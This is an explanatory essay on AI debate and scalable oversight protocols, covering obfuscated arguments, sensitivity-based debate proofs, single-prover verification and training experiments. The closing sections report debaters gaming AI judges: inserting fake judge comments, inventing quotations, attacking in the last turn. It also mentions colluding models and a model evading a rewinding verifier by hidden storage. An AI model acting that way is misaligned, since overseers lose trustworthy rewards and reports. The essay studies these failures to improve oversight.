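Beth Barnes responded to the first version in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into subclaims. She also called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading" and expected the authors to change it, but the corrected version kept it.

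Barnes thought the problem might be manageable. It might rarely arise in practice, either because her recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments does not work for arbitrary claims or because debaters usually have a short, stable argument for anything they know. She thought counterexamples to the claim about short, stable arguments were easy to find, though perhaps rare. One, from Paul Christiano, is a model that has learned to translate without seeing any translated texts and cannot easily explain why its translations are right. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her trials may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

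The other way is a protocol that can detect when debaters would know where to look for a flaw. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so a long proof may deserve trust even though every step matters. By contrast, in the obfuscated argument about factors, nobody knows which range to examine. Such a protocol would let honest debaters win with some large, unstable arguments. Prover-estimator debate does not do this and instead relies on Alice finding a stable argument.

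When another reader asked which claims might lack stable arguments, Barnes replied that the 2025 definition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. The corrected definition admits such arguments by allowing ρ to exceed 1, but the shrinking rewards make long ones impractical. Barnes added that an argument must be compact as well as stable, and that these requirements are in tension because extra evidence makes an argument longer. She thinks the important factor is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest.

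Geoffrey Irving agreed with her assessment. He said his team hoped to run more human trials and build data sets to reveal obfuscated arguments, because earlier experiments had been too small or too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage closely with each debate. She also wanted experiments to test whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

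Jacob Pfau questioned Barnes's conclusion. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their views significantly on learning that these arguments threaten only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness.

Pfau agreed that researchers should find out how often stable arguments exist, and he proposed a test. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge cannot, and they argue over whether the proof uses another specific theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which approach a textbook would naturally take. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this debate.

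## Sensitivity-based debate and the limit on all such protocols

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to give probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, and a different Alice may require a different Bob. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published another protocol for the same stable arguments. Bob works out how easily errors in Alice's answers could overturn her conclusion, instead of estimating probabilities, and uses the result to decide which answer to examine. They also proved that no protocol for these arguments can do much better if it can use only human judges' answers to questions, and not how the judges reach them.

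### The rules

All parties again agree beforehand on a rule for combining the answers to subclaims, and now also on a limit ρ for how sensitive an argument may be. A debate with *d* levels then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers each one yes or no. She loses at once if the agreed rule, applied to these answers, contradicts her answer to the current claim.
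3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the figure exceeds ρ, she loses at once.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim until the debate has gone through all *d* levels.
5. The judge answers the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the judge's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

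The third step stops Alice if she claims that exactly 50 of 99 studies support her. Bob can object to the argument itself instead of checking all 50.

Alice's job is also simpler here, because she gives only yes-or-no answers and Bob chooses which subclaim to pursue. In prover-estimator debate she made that choice, so she had to know where Bob's probabilities were most wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this need for accurate estimates among that protocol's open problems.

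### Fractional block sensitivity

Bob's calculation measures fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how much of its input an algorithm must read. Suppose Alice claims that an effect in some data is real. Under the agreed rule, the claim holds if the data are genuine and at least two of three separate analyses find the effect. Alice answers yes to all four subclaims. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if all were reversed. The minimal sensitive blocks here are the answer about the data alone and any two answers about the analyses.

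Give every sensitive block *B* a weight *w*_*B*. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to this linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under limits that are themselves sums:

maximise Σ *w*_*B* over all sensitive blocks *B*,

where every *w*_*B* ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim *i*, the weights of the blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1.

In the example, the best weights are 1 for the data and 1/2 for each pair of analyses, which total 2.5. Each analysis belongs to two pairs, so the weights of those pairs add up to exactly its limit of 1. *Fractional* refers to weights such as 1/2. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) notes that allowing only weights of 0 and 1 gives an older measure called block sensitivity, which is 2 here.

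The weights also show how hard errors can be to detect. Dividing each weight by the total, 2.5, gives the probability of picking that block of errors at random. A block picked this way always overturns the conclusion, yet each subclaim is wrong only 1/2.5, or 40 per cent, of the time. The fractional block sensitivity of an honest Alice's argument is therefore the same number as the ρ in the stability condition.

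Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimum. In this case the dual puts a weight *t*ᵢ on each subclaim:

minimise Σ *t*ᵢ over all subclaims *i*,

where every *t*ᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks without overloading any element, and the second as spreading weight over the elements so that it hits every block. Bob solves the second program and picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ divided by the total weight.

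| Subclaim | Weight | Bob's chance of picking it |
|---|---|---|
| The data are genuine | 1 | 40% |
| The first analysis finds the effect | 1/2 | 20% |
| The second analysis finds the effect | 1/2 | 20% |
| The third analysis finds the effect | 1/2 | 20% |

If the effect is not real, either the data are faked or at least two analyses fail to find it. In either case, Bob has at least a 40 per cent chance of picking a false answer. If he were equally likely to pick each of the four answers, he would find faked data only 25 per cent of the time.

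### Why Bob catches a wrong answer at least once in ρᵈ runs

The proof generalises this example. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let *B* be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Her answers to the subclaims lead to her conclusion, because otherwise she would have lost at step 2. Reversing the answers in *B* gives the correct answers, which lead to the opposite conclusion, so *B* is a sensitive block.

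The weights in *B* therefore add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, because otherwise Alice would have lost at step 3. The probability that Bob picks a subclaim in *B* is the weight in *B* divided by the total weight, so it is at least 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer one level down, and the same reasoning applies however she adapts to his earlier choices. After *d* levels, the probability that she is still defending a wrong answer, or has already lost, is at least ρ^(−*d*). If she is still defending one, the judge contradicts her.

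Bob needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. In the 2018 game, he needs to know which subclaim is false.

Suppose that, in the vote where 66 of 99 studies support a claim, each supporting study rests on another such vote, and each of those rests on a third vote. If the claim is false, at least 17 of Alice's 66 yes answers are wrong. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and ignores the 33 no answers, so he picks a false answer with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 per cent.

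Over three levels, Bob catches Alice with probability at least (17/66)³, or about 1.7 per cent. He therefore needs about 58.5 runs on average, each ending in one judgement. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. Alice must answer 297 subclaims in every run, so she gives about 17,000 answers over 58 runs.

The saving disappears for the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano built from formal logic. In those trees, each claim follows from two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2. A tree with ten levels and one false leaf among 1,024 takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs on average. Bob's inability to name the flaw no longer makes him lose such a debate, but finding it takes as many runs as picking leaves at random.

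### What the calculation costs Bob

The dual program has one constraint for each sensitive block, and there can be up to 2^*q* − 1 blocks. The vote on 99 studies has 2⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Bob doesn't have to list them, because every yes answer counts equally in a vote and must get the same weight. Other rules don't have this shortcut. For an arbitrary formula, even finding out whether a sensitive block exists requires solving the satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient general method.

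Li and colleagues call Bob's strategy efficiently computable, but they give a running time for an honest Alice but not for Bob. They do assume that the agreed rule is simple, and with nine subclaims Bob would have at most 511 constraints. He also doesn't need the exact optimum, since the proof works with any weights that satisfy every constraint and add up to at most ρ.

Checking an objection at step 3 is easier than finding one. Bob can present a solution to the first program whose weights add up to more than ρ, and the judge's computer can confirm that each block in it overturns the conclusion. Bob therefore cannot win by making a false objection to a stable argument. He never has to list more than *q* blocks, because a program with *q* limits always has a best solution with at most *q* weights above zero.

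The table compares the guarantees with those of prover-estimator debate. The last row assumes that a win is worth one point more than a loss.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity-based debate |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give probabilities Alice cannot tell from the truth | Derive probabilities from the agreed rule and Alice's answers |
| Does Bob's strategy depend on Alice's? | Yes | No |
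| Where the guarantee holds | On average over many questions | On each question |
| Bound on Bob's work, ignoring constants | *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η² | *d* linear programs with up to 2^*q* − 1 constraints each |
| Honest Alice's advantage in one debate, for three levels of the vote | About 0.0044 | At least 0.017 |

Because the guarantee holds for each question, being honest about everything else does not let Alice lie safely about a rare but important subject. She would also gain nothing by changing her strategy after Bob had finished training.

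### Whether honesty is a dominant strategy

Li and colleagues say that following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does.

The claim is correct for Alice if she can find a tree of subclaims within the limit ρ and answer every subclaim in it. She then wins every run against any Bob by being honest, and no strategy can do better.

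Without such a tree, honesty may be Alice's worst option. Suppose the limit ρ is 4 and 55 of the 99 studies support a true claim. If she reports this truthfully, the sensitivity is 55/6, or about 9.2, which exceeds the limit, so she loses at once. Even 65 supporting studies would be too few, since 65/16 is slightly above 4. She could instead say that 66 studies support the claim, which passes the check but makes 11 of her 66 yes answers false. Bob picks a false one with probability 1/6, and if she defends it with the smallest possible lies at the two lower levels, a single run exposes her with a probability of only about 1/90. The limit thus gives Alice a reason to exaggerate the evidence for a true claim. Raising ρ to 50 would admit every majority but allow a liar to survive 125,000 runs on average.

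For Bob, the claim is wrong if the debate is run only once. If he knew where the flaw was, he could pick it and win every time, while sampling may win only 1.7 per cent of the time. If he had only noticed that Alice tends to lie about older studies, he would also do better by picking those. Sampling guarantees him a minimum chance of winning. No other way of picking guarantees a higher one, because the first linear program shows that, whatever probabilities Bob uses, some sensitive block has at most a 1/ρ chance of containing his pick.

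Repeating the debate narrows the gap if Bob wins overall whenever he wins any run. An honest Alice still wins because she never loses a run, but a dishonest Alice must win every run. The table shows the guarantee for three levels of the vote.

| Runs | Sampling catches a liar at least | A Bob who knew the flaw could gain at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 98.3 points |
| 58 | 63.2% | 36.8 points |
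| 174 | 95.0% | 5.0 points |
| 268 | 99.0% | 1.0 point |
| 535 | 99.99% | 0.01 points |

In general, a number of runs proportional to ρᵈ log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, leaves a liar with a negligible chance of winning. Sampling is then a dominant strategy for Bob, except for a tiny margin. This matters for training because Bob's target stays fixed while Alice learns, whereas the estimator's target moves with her. But developers must either do hundreds of runs per question or accept a weak signal from each run. In a single run, a liar who faces a perfect sampler may win 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for an honest Alice.

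An ordinary program could also play the honest Bob, at least when the linear program is easy to solve, because he uses only the agreed rule, Alice's answers and random numbers, not any learned knowledge of the subject.

### A limit of about ρᵈ queries

To show that sampling is nearly optimal, Li and colleagues merge Bob and the judge into a single checker. It sees Alice's whole tree, can communicate with her without limit, and can choose each question to the human-judgement oracle based on earlier answers. The only restriction is that it can ask the oracle at most *m* questions. Every leaf of the tree must contain a different question, since otherwise one answer might settle many leaves.

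Suppose the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every split. The proof compares the real oracle with a second one whose answers differ at some leaves, which reverses the conclusion. A good checker must accept Alice's claim under one oracle and reject it under the other. It can distinguish them only by querying a leaf where they differ, so the proof requires finding such leaves that the checker is unlikely to query.

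For a tree with one split, we draw a sensitive block at random, with probabilities proportional to the optimal weights in the first linear program. Each leaf then falls into the block with probability at most 1/ρ. If the checker asks *m* questions, at most *m*/ρ of them fall into the block on average, so at least one block receives no more than this average. For a tree with more levels, we choose such a block at the top split, then another within each subclaim in that block, and so on. Each added level divides the checker's chances by ρ again.

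Reversing the answers at the leaves chosen in this way reverses the conclusion but changes the probability that the checker accepts by at most *m*/ρᵈ. A checker that errs with probability at most ε under either oracle therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries. For three levels of the vote and an error rate of one in three, the minimum is 20 queries, and Bob's sampling achieves the same error rate in 64 runs. The protocol is thus within a constant factor of the limit on each tree, which Li and colleagues call instance optimality.

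The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it limits the debaters' computation more than human labour. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same tree with one human judgement, but only after Bob has predicted the answers at all 970,299 leaves. Bob could also save human labour in the new protocol by predicting the judge's answer at the end of each run and asking a person only when Alice's answer differs from his prediction.

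Two features of the proof leave room for better protocols. The second oracle may give answers that no real population would give, and a debater who has learned how people judge similar questions might rule out many such alternatives without a query. The proof also assumes that the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement, but suggest that some weaker departure from this assumption might allow better protocols. They also hope that future protocols could exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which sampling does not use.

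### Why IP = PSPACE fails with a black box

Interactive proofs with a single prover run into the same obstacle. A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can query the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Shamir's theorem that IP equals PSPACE does not relativise. The equality holds for some oracles, but *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor et al., 1992) proved that it fails with probability 1 if a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers.

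The proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the strings of length *n*. A computer with little memory can solve it by going through all 2ⁿ strings and keeping track of whether the number of yes answers so far is odd or even, so the problem is in PSPACE relative to the oracle.

With a single prover, a verifier that makes a million queries will almost certainly miss any given string, since there are about 10³⁰ strings for *n* = 100. Suppose the count is odd and the prover convinces the verifier of this with probability above 2/3. Reversing the oracle's answer to one string that the verifier queries with probability below 1/3 makes the count even. The change affects the verifier only if it queries that string, so a prover who sends the same messages as before still convinces it that the count is odd with probability above 1/3. Soundness requires that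 probability to be below 1/3, so the verifier gives an unreliable answer in one of the two cases.

Shamir's polynomials don't help here because his random tests need answers at points that aren't strings of bits, and an oracle is defined only on strings of bits. Similarly, a person can say whether a clause in a contract is clear, but there is no question halfway between that one and the same question about the next clause.

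Two debaters with unlimited computing power can still settle the question by repeated halving, as in the debate about counting primes. With limited computing power, they lose this advantage, because reversing any one answer switches the count between odd and even. Each subclaim is therefore its own sensitive block, and ρ equals *q*. Sampling then takes about *q*ᵈ runs, as many as there are leaves.

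Chang and colleagues found that the result depends on how reliable the verifier has to be. They define a class IPP, in which the verifier only has to accept true statements with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, by however small a margin. IPP equals PSPACE for every oracle. The difficulty is therefore getting a useful margin, which is also the problem with a debate that exposes a liar once in *q*ᵈ runs.

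### One prover instead of two

In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi ask which computations a single prover can still establish when the verifier relies on human judgement. They start from a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol of this kind works for all computations. If the output depends on every oracle answer being correct, the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore restrict either the computation or the oracle.

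Their main restriction is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The cryptographic version of the protocol is the easiest to follow:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of this list. The prover can later open any entry and show that it matches the fingerprint.
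3. It proves that the computation, run with the answers on the list, gives the claimed output. This step needs no oracle, so established proof methods work.
4. The verifier opens 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list must be wrong. The probability that 2/ε random checks all miss them is at most 1/*e*², or about 14 per cent, and repeating the checks reduces it further. For ε = 0.05, the verifier needs 40 human judgements, even if the computation uses a million.

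The table lists the four protocols, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors and the overhead of added security. Here ℓ is the number of questions in the full computation, *D* is the length of its longest chain of steps, and *n* is the length of the input.

| What the protocol covers | Which cheating provers it stops | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computations whose questions don't depend on earlier answers | All | 1/ε | εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n* |
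| Robust computations with questions in *k* successive stages | All | *k*/ε | *k*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) |
| Robust computations | Those that cannot break the cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* |
| Any computation, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Those that cannot break the cryptography | 1 | *n* |

The first two protocols don't use cryptography, but they require more work from the verifier. The term εℓ*D* would grow in proportion to the whole computation if ε were fixed. However, a computation that tolerates 5 per cent of answers being wrong also tolerates 0.1 per cent, so the verifier can use a smaller ε. For a million questions and ε = 0.001, both εℓ and 1/ε are 1,000. The fourth protocol suits databases, which programmers can convert into polynomials. It does not help with human judgement, for the same reason that Shamir's method doesn't.

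Robustness is closely related to fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues point out that if a computation is ε-robust, its sensitivity is at most about 1/ε, and that checking entries uniformly corresponds to giving every subclaim the same weight. Choosing the weights can reduce the number of checks needed. To overturn the three-level vote, at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 leaves must be wrong, so uniform sampling finds a wrong leaf about once in 198 checks. Bob checks only leaves where Alice said yes at every level, so he needs about 58.5 checks on average.

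The definition in *How to Avoid Debate* is also strict, because the computation must be robust on every input. A majority vote fails this test if even one possible question would produce a close result. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is natural where people make mistakes, and that designers could often add it by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This redundancy protects the output against errors but doesn't make it easier to verify. In the chain of ten steps discussed earlier, replacing each step with a vote of 15 raises the average number of random checks needed to find a false answer from 10 to 18.75.

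*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) requires robustness only on the input in question. It also avoids cryptography, partly because AI systems are producing results that bear on cryptographic assumptions. The verifier replaces the fingerprint by saving the AI model's state after the model has worked out the list. It then asks about one entry, restores the saved state, and asks about another, so no answer can depend on the other questions, as in cross-examination. This guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

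In a test, Guan and colleagues used as the oracle the kind of judge from the 2018 MNIST experiment, which identifies a digit from six pixels. Their computations called the oracle between 256 and about 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to reduce the chance of accepting a wrong output to 1 in 2⁴⁰. Verification became faster than running the computation directly at about seven million oracle calls, and took an eighth of the time for the largest computation. So few random checks are enough only if around 30 per cent of the oracle's answers must be wrong to produce a wrong output, so these computations were very robust.

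*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) removes the need for robustness by having the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer. The prover can then show that it used only genuine answers, so the verifier doesn't have to ask the oracle again. But when the oracle is a person, they must answer every question in the computation and sign each answer, so the method saves the verifier's time but not the human labour that debate is supposed to save.

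*How to Avoid Debate* identifies the need for a truthful debater as the most worrying assumption behind debate. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any AI model can be trusted. This is a strong objection to the debates of 2018, because the judge depends on a capable and honest Bob. It is much weaker against sensitivity-based debate, where a program that samples at random can replace Bob.

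The single-prover protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the whole computation before it starts, which debate may not. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to verify tasks that people don't know how to do. In sensitivity-based debate, Alice devises the subclaims as she goes, and the others only need to agree on how each set of answers settles the claim above it. A capable opponent remains most useful for fragile arguments. If a contract is sound only if all of its 10,000 clauses are, a verifier who checks clauses at random needs thousands of human judgements to find one bad clause, while a Bob who can read the whole contract can point to that clause, so only one judgement is needed.

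## Fallible judges and training that may miss the equilibrium

Every protocol so far assumes that the judge is right about the final claim and that training brings the debaters close to the equilibrium, but the theorems do not prove either assumption. In sensitivity-based debate, a simple program can replace Bob, but it cannot correct the judge's mistakes, and developers still have to train Alice.

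### A judge who runs out of patience

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a judge who reasons well but hears only part of the evidence. In its model, feature debate, a world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The debaters argue over the value of *f*, a quantity that depends on the features, such as the probability that a contract is sound. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers simultaneously, then take turns revealing features, *N* each. The model excludes lies about features because the judge could check a disputed feature and punish the liar.

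The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each world is, updates them after every argument, and ends with an estimate *f̂*. If the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first receives

|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|,

and the second receives the negative of that. Each debater therefore wants an answer close to what the judge will finally believe, whether or not it is true.

If *f* depends on at most *N* features, the equilibrium answer is correct, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. But for some questions that depend on *N* + 1 features, the worst-case error of the equilibrium answer is as large as possible, and for others the average error is 1/2.

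Suppose a contract is sound only if all ten of its clauses are. All ten are sound, but the judge initially gives each an even chance of being so. Each debater may make three arguments. The honest debater shows three sound clauses, while the dishonest one mentions three irrelevant facts, since showing any clause would help the other side. Seven clauses remain unseen, so the judge puts the chance of a sound contract at 1 in 128. Both debaters can predict this, so at equilibrium both answer "about 0.8 per cent", although the contract is sound.

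This judge updates correctly on each clause but ignores that an opponent chose what to show. If the contract had contained a bad clause, the dishonest debater would have pointed to it. A judge who took this into account could accept the contract after one round. The 2018 game depends on the same inference, which is reliable only to the extent that Bob is.

Debaters can also stall. Suppose a claim has an unlikely flaw and an equally unlikely fix, so that at first neither affects the judge's estimate. The dishonest debater reveals the flaw, the estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix has five parts, the honest debater needs five turns to answer one accusation.

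Debate works better when evidence is independent, because the effects on the odds multiply and each debater does best to present the strongest evidence first. For example, if the odds start even, ten facts each double the odds in favour of a claim, and three facts each divide them by four, then all thirteen facts together put the odds at 16 to 1 in favour.

| Facts each debater may show | Odds after the debate | Judge's final belief |
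|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 64 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 to 64 | 33% |
| 7 | 128 to 64 | 67% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 64 | 94% |

The full evidence justifies 94 per cent confidence in the claim, but a short debate favours the side with a few strong points over the side with many weak ones. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as starting with the wrong beliefs. If the judge in this example started at 100 to 1 against the claim, the full evidence would raise their confidence in it to only about 14 per cent, and further rounds would not help.

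Developers can look for some of these failures without knowing the right answers. If reversing the order in which the debaters speak moves the judge's final belief by 40 percentage points, the equilibrium answer for at least one order must be wrong by at least 20 points. This test would not detect the biased judge, whose final belief is the same whoever speaks first.

### Errors that people make consistently

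Consistent mistakes by judges don't cancel out over many debates the way random ones tend to. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AISI, 2025) drops the assumption that human judgement is correct. It assumes instead that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

To guard against such errors, the protocol lets Bob choose a set of questions before the debate that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate puts one of these questions to the judge, Bob may change the answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on every set of this size. For example, if μ consists of 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 per cent, Bob can change ten answers. He can defeat an argument that rests on a single answer or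 on a vote of 501 to 499, but not one that rests on a vote of 600 to 400.

Bob cannot write down his set if μ covers a huge number of questions. As in cross-examination, the system instead saves a copy of Bob at the start and asks it about each question as it arises. Sampling questions from μ shows whether the copy rejects too many. Bob would need to work out his policy before the debate begins, which may be very hard.

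The choice of μ also matters. Suppose μ covers the questions people normally face, and people are right about 99.9 per cent of them. Trained debaters might still steer every debate towards strange questions that make up less than 0.1 per cent of μ, and people could be wrong about all of those. Developers could instead define μ as the questions they observe trained debaters putting to the judge, but they would then have to assume that people are right about nearly all of these questions.

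One reader doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's new power. Everything relevant to a question may be a tiny fraction of μ, in which case Bob can rewrite all of it. Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply was that developers could compare ordinary judgements with those of larger teams of experts who have more time. Another was that they could raise ε until the method stopped making progress and then lower it a little. The second approach sets ε by whether the method makes progress, so it doesn't show that people's real error rate is below ε.

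### Learning when every sentence is a move

Even with a perfect judge, debaters have to find the equilibrium through training. Theorists study this process using regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over *T* rounds by always playing the best single action. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret small, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask whether this is feasible when a move is a piece of text. If responses are *n* bits long, there are *N* = 2ⁿ possible actions, far too many for the usual methods, whose computation per round grows with *N*. Chen and colleagues therefore assume an oracle that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the action that would have done best against them. A capable language model might play this role.

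Such an oracle is not enough by itself, because a player who always gives the best reply to the past is predictable. In matching pennies, an opponent who foresees the reply wins every round. An earlier result shows that, in general, an efficient learner with this oracle can still have regret of about √*N*. If random noise is added to each action's past payoff before the oracle picks the best one, regret grows only as √(*T* ln *N*).

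For responses of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, ln *N* is about 693. Ignoring constant factors, average regret falls below 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds. The three-level example of prover-estimator debate required both debaters to be within about 0.0019 of their best payoff. Reaching that would take roughly 190 million rounds at this rate.

These figures assume that the oracle always finds the best reply, which is unrealistic for obfuscated arguments. The guarantee also applies to the average of the strategies used during training, but developers normally deploy the last one.

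Chen and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-3.5 on 100 reading-comprehension questions. Adding noise to the debaters' scores and randomness to their replies led the judge to choose the right answer more often, but the experiment did not train the models. Much of the other work from 2023 and 2024 also used untrained debaters, which helped judges mainly when they could read something the judge could not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first report that training debaters made judges more accurate. Its debaters had to defend assigned answers, so it could not show whether training leads a debater to choose an honest one.

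### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. In each debate, the prover argued that a given answer was correct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 acted as the judge, which checked the last subclaim several times and took the majority vote.

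The prover and the estimator started as separate copies of a very small Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, since the prover is the leader in this game.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its errors fluctuated without lasting improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one needed four days and 200 gigabytes of memory for 120 rounds. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims above them. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent at every level, even though it could read the passage.

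Guan and Hou published the paper on 23 June 2026, a month before the correction to the main theorem, so they worked from the 2025 rules, which they simplified. They removed the prover's output on whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, although the original rewards depend on it. They also trained the estimator to minimise its squared error against the judge's answers instead of minimising the prover's reward, so the game was no longer zero-sum.

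Guan and Hou report that the theorem's conditions did not hold in their experiment. The estimator's probabilities were unreliable, the subclaims drifted from the original question, the judge's verdicts were noisy, and the prover did not come close to a best reply. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens at the equilibrium, because training never got near it.

The training curves do not support the abstract's claim that some of the degenerate strategies exploited the estimator's weaknesses, because the prover barely changed. Guan and Hou argue that the failure was structural and not just a matter of scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They did not test obfuscated arguments and do not regard their results as refuting the protocol.

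### Debates over mathematics problems

Larger models have learned from simpler games. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (July 2026) reports an experiment in which one debater proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, the other criticised it, and a judge decided whether the solution was correct. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both debaters, and the judge was either Qwen itself or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

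The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer, and with training on the known answers, which they expected to give the highest accuracy. They ran each version once. With the weak judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than consultancy but less accurate ones than training on the known answers. With the stronger judge, the three methods were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could already recognise nearly all the correct solutions.

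After about 50 training steps of the four-turn game, the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed at first that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

The solutions nevertheless kept improving. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 80 per cent of correct solutions and 95 per cent of wrong ones. A correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. The training method compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so harshness that affects all solutions equally cancels out. The critic's behaviour also fits the rules of the game, which reward it for every rejection and let it speak last.

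Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used stronger models and harder problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Alice solved a problem, Bob criticised her solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest.

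When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy first rose and then fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge into her solutions. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60 per cent mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Alice trained with Bob, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

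| Training method | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| AI judge, debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two methods. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. On tasks without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

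Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers and then trained her as usual. She learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is some evidence that training can recover from a dishonest start, though they call it a mild test because a prompt is easier to overcome than dishonesty learned in training.

These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote at length and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, he used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. When the team weakened the judge further, he invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that players will probably learn to hack the judge during debate training unless developers restrict them.

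In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts. They accept that he may lie, because after training developers keep only Alice's first answer. Their aim is more modest than the 2018 hope that both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try to win, and that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

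In the theorems, a recursive debate leaves the judge with one small claim, whereas in these games Gemini Flash Lite had to assess a complete solution. Since only the final answer counted, if the judge noticed a flaw in the reasoning, it still had to work out whether the answer was right.

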